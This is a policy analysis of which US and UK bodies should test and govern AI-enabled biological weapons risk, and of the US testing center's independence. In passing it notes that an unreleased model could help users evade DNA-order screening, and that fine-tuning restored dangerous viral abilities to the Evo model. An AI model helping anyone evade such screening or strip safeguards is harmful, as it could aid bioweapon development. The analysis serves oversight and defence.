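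The departments bring different expertise and resources to work on biological risk. Energy's national laboratories, ten of which joined the taskforce, have powerful computers and long experience with classified work. Homeland Security studies biological threats and helps with forensic work after an attack. Health and Human Services includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks. A month after the taskforce began, experts from NIH and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests on OpenAI's o1.

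It is unclear whether TRAINS still meets under that name, but its function survived the change of administration. In a June 2025 statement, Lutnick told the renamed center to coordinate with other agencies on evaluations. He gave Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community as examples, but not Health and Human Services. The department may well still take part, since these were only examples, but its omission fits a wider tendency to treat AI and biology as a matter of national security more than public health. The people who would have to treat the victims should have some say in which dangers the center tests for first.

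The White House normally settles that sort of question among departments, but in 2025 it lost most of the people who did this work. Congress had created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022, but the new administration left it almost empty. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work on the National Security Council staff, resigned in July 2025, the same month the AI Action Plan gave the center its biological testing task. That left the center with a clear instruction to measure biological risk but few people above it whose job was to act on the results. The White House has been rebuilding its biosecurity staff in 2026.

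### A classified process for cyber only

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave national security agencies a formal role in testing AI models for hacking risks, but not for biological risks. The tests are classified.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also points out that the order has no published criteria for choosing the trusted partners, and it wants NIST to write some.

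Biological testing still depends on the center's voluntary agreements, unless the unreleased August framework added biology. The center's role is to lead *unclassified* evaluations.

That word limits what the center can do alone, because some of the most informative biological tests would draw on secret knowledge of what past weapons programmes tried and where they failed. The center can ask Energy or Defense for help with such tests, but no public document gives any one agency the lead on them. For cyber, by contrast, it is widely understood that the National Security Agency is in charge.

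### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening is the point at which a plan on a computer most often has to become a purchase, and neither institute runs it.

The UK science department's screening guidance of October 2024 was still voluntary two years later, and the government described making it mandatory as an option, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A British supplier can therefore skip the checks without breaking a screening law.

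The United States went further and then partly retreated. In 2024 the Biden White House published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. The AI Action Plan called for enforceable screening that July, but the August deadline passed without a new framework, leaving universities and suppliers unsure which rules applied. Even a restored framework of this kind would not bind buyers who use private money, because it works through research grants.

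The institutes' tests could still help the people who do the screening. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra could help users evade these checks, which led OpenAI to fix it. The finding was also relevant to DNA suppliers, who need to know what kinds of evasion a model might suggest. But testers report to the developer that gave them access, so warning suppliers takes a separate decision and perhaps the developer's consent.

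### One misuse attempt, from chatbot to outbreak

The effect of all this is easier to see in a single invented case. Someone who intends harm asks a chatbot for help, orders genetic material, works on it in a laboratory and eventually causes an outbreak. These are the main bodies that could act:

| Stage | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer; MI5 and the police, if they learn of the user | The developer; the FBI, if it learns of the user |
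| The order | The supplier, if it screens; the police, if it reports | The supplier, if it screens; federal research funders; the FBI, if the supplier reports |
| The laboratory | The Health and Safety Executive; the police | CDC and the Department of Agriculture, for listed agents; NIH, for institutions it funds; the FBI |
| The outbreak | UKHSA and the health service; the Animal and Plant Health Agency | CDC and state health departments; the Department of Agriculture |

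Developing a biological weapon is a crime in both countries, so the police or the FBI can step in at any stage once they have grounds for suspicion, but getting those grounds early enough is difficult.

By the first stage, the institutes have already attacked the model's safeguards before its release, and the developer may have fixed the weaknesses they found. Neither institute has a published role in monitoring users after release, so usually only the developer sees the request. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic flagged five instances between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. Anthropic did not claim that these users meant harm. An intelligence service can judge intent much better than a company can, provided that the company passes the case on. If the person runs a downloaded open model at home, no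 company is watching and this stage provides no warning.

If many users were getting past the safeguards and the developer refused to withdraw the model, UK AISI would have no stated power to force it to. Ministers would have to persuade the developer or find a power elsewhere. The US center has no stated power to force a withdrawal either, but the administration got Anthropic to suspend a model over its cyber abilities, so a determined White House could probably do the same over biology.

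At the second stage, a careful supplier may notice a suspicious order, refuse it and report the customer. The customer can then try a less careful supplier. No British body can punish that supplier simply for failing to screen orders, and the American grant conditions don't apply to private buyers.

British law is strongest on laboratories. Anyone who genetically modifies micro-organisms must notify the Health and Safety Executive of the premises, whoever pays for the work, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must tell the Home Office and accept police checks on their security. American rules depend more on the organism and on who funds the institution. CDC and the Department of Agriculture register and inspect laboratories that hold listed agents, and NIH sets safety conditions for institutions that take its money. A privately funded American laboratory working on unlisted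 organisms faces far less federal inspection. That gap matters more as biological AI models improve, because a list of known agents is a poor guide to new designs. In both countries, registers will also omit anyone working in secret.

Once people fall ill, the health agencies take charge, and they have ample authority to test, trace and treat. They can start without knowing that AI was involved, but investigators need to know because the same model may be helping someone else. Investigators would have to get the user's records from the developer, then find out whether the model could have provided the help the user lacked. UK AISI or the US center would be the obvious body to run that test, but neither has a published duty to do it. The Cabinet Office says UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to serious incidents that involve autonomous AI agents.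 UKHSA, which would run the response to an outbreak, is not named as part of that work.

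## What are the arguments for and against giving the institutes the lead?

Few people in this debate object to the institutes testing AI models for biological danger. The disagreement is about what should happen after the tests. Some want the US center to write binding rules and fine companies that break them, while others would put a different department in charge or concentrate on controls that have little to do with AI models. People also disagree, so far mostly in the US, about whether a small office inside a government department can report bad news freely.

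### Early access, skilled staff and a single contact

The institutes see models before the public does, so they can find a weakness while the developer still has time to fix it. A health agency or a police force usually learns of the problem later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article from an AI news site, notes that the developers' safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US center, although the center also has agreements with both companies. The center may have reported some privately. But UK AISI had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff, and a body without enough money and staff to test the models gains less from early access.

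The institutes' early access to AI models supports giving them the lead only in measuring risk. SecureBio, a private group, also gets access to unreleased models, and nobody suggests that it should write the rules.

Another argument for giving the institutes the lead is the expertise of their staff. Transformer reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Georgia Adamson and Gregory Allen call the center's work on AI and biosecurity "unique and urgently needed" in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (August 2025). They want the center to lead the testing of biological AI models as well as chatbots, with help from the TRAINS taskforce of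 federal departments. The taskforce seems to be available to help, since NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that it kept expanding under the center's leadership and was still active in May 2026.

A sceptic can reply that the center's talent is mostly in machine learning and that it borrows or buys much of its biology expertise. That is a reason to share the work of measuring the risks, but it doesn't identify a better leader, because no other department has a fully developed ability to evaluate them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes that ability as a technology in which the United States has "woefully underinvested".

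Companies also like having one contact in government. Lutnick gave the center that role in 2025, and OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer a tester that can't fine them, but working with a single competent team also saves them from explaining the same model to several departments.

The arrangement counted for little in one high-stakes case, when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable over their cyber abilities. The center seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed the center's head, Chris Fall. Yet Transformer found that the center was peripheral to the decision, which emerged from a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. A warning about biological risk would probably reach the same people, and they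 would be no more obliged to heed it.

### Should the tester also write the rules?

The most ambitious plan for the center comes from Harvard's Belfer Center. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Congress make the federal center the one body with the power to decide which models need testing, set risk thresholds, try to break the models' safeguards, examine how AI companies govern themselves and issue binding rules on biology. It would have to consult experts at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Energy Department's national laboratories and the Defense Department.

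Supporters of giving the institutes the lead start from the claim that no federal body can now govern AI-enabled biological risk. They also have a practical reason for letting testers write the rules. The institutes would test, among other things, whether a model can help non-experts do work that normally requires practical knowledge gained in a laboratory. A rule against releasing such a model without strong safeguards works only if its author knows how to detect that ability, and the institutes are among the few bodies that have tried.

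The main drawback is that developers might be less forthcoming with a regulator than with testers who can't punish them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would make testing compulsory, but offer tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits to firms that do more than the minimum. That would give testers access to the model, but it is less certain to secure the informal help that makes a short testing period productive, such as an engineer explaining why a test keeps failing.

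Raj Panjabi sees a different problem in that nobody has agreed in advance what action a bad result should trigger. He was the top biosecurity official in the Biden White House and now sits on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already chosen sustained spread between people as the trigger for action, and hospital data from the area showed no unusual rise in cases.

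AI has no equivalent trigger, so experts have no agreed definition of a dangerous threshold. In August 2026 Steph Guerra, lead author of a report from the research organisation RAND, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A month later Bill Gates said that AI had crossed a threshold in its ability to support a biological attack. The two may agree about the facts but mean different things by "threshold".

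Panjabi proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. To detect this, he wants independent evaluators to test models before release.
- A customer orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs one through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to mark and trace what biological design tools produce.
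- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The response here is wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesis machines.

UK AISI's internal laboratory studies with novices may already have produced evidence for the first trigger, but no government has published the definition needed to judge whether that evidence is enough.

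Panjabi's criticism therefore supports a stronger mandate for the institutes, provided that someone with authority commits to a response beforehand. The voluntary accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed on 6 October 2026 makes no such commitment. It calls for monitoring and independent assessment but leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

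### Controls that have nothing to do with the model

Many of the ways to stop a biological attack do not depend on AI institutes. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) summarises nine measures that RAND recommends, covering access to information, access to materials, detection of misuse and deterrence. RAND counts good public health preparation as a deterrent because it makes an attack less likely to succeed. An AI institute could lead on a few of these measures at most.

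American policy on synthetic DNA already follows this logic. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes the White House's National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. Suppliers and their customers must comply, but developers of AI models do not necessarily have to. NIST, the center's parent agency, will write the standards and test methods for other bodies to use.

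This is a good argument against giving an AI institute all four jobs, but a weak one against letting it lead on the models. DNA suppliers can't test unreleased models, so they would still rely on the institute's warnings.

Accidents raise a similar question about who should lead. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue in GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) that policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to honest mistakes. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments. Some will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have little safety training. Sudarshan and Hersman call them "gray zone" actors. Even if each experiment is no riskier than before, more experiments will mean more accidents.

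The institutes' tests are badly suited to preventing laboratory accidents. A model may be right to help a careless user, and the danger then comes from the user's poor ventilation or training, which laboratory inspectors understand far better than AI researchers do. Sudarshan and Hersman suggest a national registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, built on existing reporting systems such as the American programme for listed pathogens. They also suggest physical containment standards for automated laboratories.

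One of their proposals does need an AI institute. It would require proof of good biosafety practice before anyone could use a model with high-risk biological abilities. Somebody would have to measure models' abilities to decide which ones qualify, and laboratory inspectors are not equipped to do that.

### Models that no agreement covers

The agreements for testing before release are with a handful of large companies, but academic groups build many biological AI models and often publish them for anyone to download. Guerra worries more about open tools and datasets than proprietary ones, because drug companies already restrict access to theirs. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI review of about 370 biological models, in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguards.

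Safeguards on open models can also fail after release. The developers of Evo, a model trained on DNA, left some viral data out of its training to keep it from generating dangerous sequences. Other researchers trained the model further on such data and recovered much of the missing ability. Even if an institute had tested the original version thoroughly, it could have learned little about the altered one.

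An institute can still test a published model without anyone's permission. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI and the center released a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A similar test of a biological model could show DNA suppliers and health agencies what to prepare for, but the institute couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

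Some critics therefore want the government to act before models are published. In 2024, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and his co-authors called for federal review of the most concerning biological models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would extend binding rules to biological models too small to count as advanced if judged only by computing power. They also want the government to set mandatory standards for releasing such models, and to host risky tools on a secure service where users can query but not download them. They don't specify which agency would run the service.

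Review before publication would burden university scientists, whose tools mostly serve medicine, and it wouldn't bind laboratories in other countries. The case for review is strongest for a small number of models, so it is important to identify those models first. UK AISI and the US center are hiring or have hired people who could do this.

### Can the US center report bad news?

Whoever leads must be able to say that a powerful company's model is dangerous, and events in Washington during 2026 have put that ability in doubt.

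In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the center. His successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST has been acting head since then, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

Reports of limits on what the center can publish began with Amrith Ramkumar's *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article as reporting, from unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Such a pause has a defensible purpose, since the order created a classified testing process and officials needed time to decide what should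 be secret. But this pause had no published end date. The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was an exception to it.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that the center be free to publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted the National Security Agency's role in cyber testing, but argued that published findings help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked Lutnick in August to justify the leadership changes and the blocked reports, but neither his letter nor Budd's mentions biology.

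The center then moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and cyber director Sean Cairncross. It also reported that Lutnick had invited both men to manage the center with him about six months earlier. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, cited two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

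Critics told the Associated Press they feared that political staff might soften or bury findings, including those on biological weapons, to please the technology industry. The administration has said little publicly in response. A White House official mentioned coordination problems to The Information. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House did not answer the specific questions and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a risk report he has commissioned from his science advisers, and his commitment to American leadership.

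Coordination was a problem, as the dispute over Anthropic's models had shown. Some people also think the center could gain influence and money by being closer to the president, and it needs both. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a biological finding. Being close to political power isn't damaging in itself. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts this among the reasons for the Institute's influence. The American arrangement is more worrying because the center's leaders have been easy to remove and its reporting lines have changed without a public explanation. Staff who have watched two directors leave within months may become cautious without being told to.

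Publication is also a poor test of independence in biology, because UK AISI too withholds many of its biological results for safety reasons. A more useful protection would be a legal duty to send complete results to the health and security agencies and to congressional committees, regardless of the White House's opinion of the results.

### Who would do what under the current proposals?

Several bills and plans would divide the work differently. None of those listed below would put an AI institute in charge of responding to an outbreak, so the table covers the other three jobs.

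| Proposal | Measuring | Setting and enforcing rules | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | Developers test their models; the center audits them and runs its own tests | The center writes binding rules and can fine companies | Published August 2026 |
| Belfer Center plan for private auditors | Licensed auditors | The government defines safe outcomes, NIST or the center writes technical standards, and the auditors enforce them | Proposal only |
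| Great American AI Act | The center studies security risks | Large developers must publish risk reports and hire auditors licensed by the center; the center's own guidance is voluntary | Discussion draft in July 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The center, as now | No new powers, but a study of whether it needs them | House Science Committee considered it in June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, before release | Developers must give the department the information it needs | Introduced; no committee action by August 2026 |
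| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | No change for AI models | The Commerce Department regulates DNA suppliers | Introduced; no committee action by August 2026 |

The Great American AI Act would give the center a firmer legal basis, but it would do little to protect the center's director from political pressure. The Commerce secretary would appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also override state laws, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that only states impose binding safety duties on American AI developers. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The draft has its own transparency duties, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that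 outside auditors would check compliance with them. But according to Transformer, companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

The Belfer Center's plan would have private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards. Private firms could hire specialists faster than a federal agency, but a company that pays for its own audit may look for a lenient auditor. The licensing body would have to be willing to take licences away from lenient auditors.

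More modest bills would mainly make the center harder to abolish. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the center's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes a Senate counterpart, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorise the center to develop voluntary standards with industry. Neither bill would require companies to submit models for biological testing.

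The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn, is the clearest challenge to the center's lead. It would have the Energy Department examine advanced models for several dangers, including help with biological weapons. Energy's advantages are that its laboratories have experience with classified work and that it does not share Commerce's duty to promote business. Some House members have discussed moving the whole center to Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon for similar reasons. A move to Energy would not solve the independence problem, though, because the president also appoints the energy secretary.

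The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would address the biological side of the risk by making every DNA supplier check orders and customers, including those who pay with private money. It would not change who tests AI models. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcome the bill for the Federation of American Scientists because they say the country lacks "clear, accountable oversight for biological risks". Another bill, from Budd and the Democrat Ed Markey, would have HHS write a national strategy for AI threats to public health. Budd also defended the center's right to publish, so he evidently sees no conflict between a strong center for testing AI and a leading role for HHS.

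Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse. A stronger bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, has already lapsed without a vote. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department with the power to block a model over biological and other security risks.

The plan from Sherwood-Randall and colleagues comes closest to reviving that power, but its recommendations on AI models, which cover hiring, information-sharing and fines, would not protect the center's director from dismissal. The events of 2026 are the best argument for adding that protection. The White House removed the head of a testing office after four days, and it could do the same to the head of a regulator. It would have more reason to, since a regulator's findings would cost companies money.

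British ministers are considering incident reporting for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If it covers biological near misses, they will have to decide who receives the reports. UK AISI could work out what the AI model contributed, but other bodies would have to find the user and inspect the laboratory.
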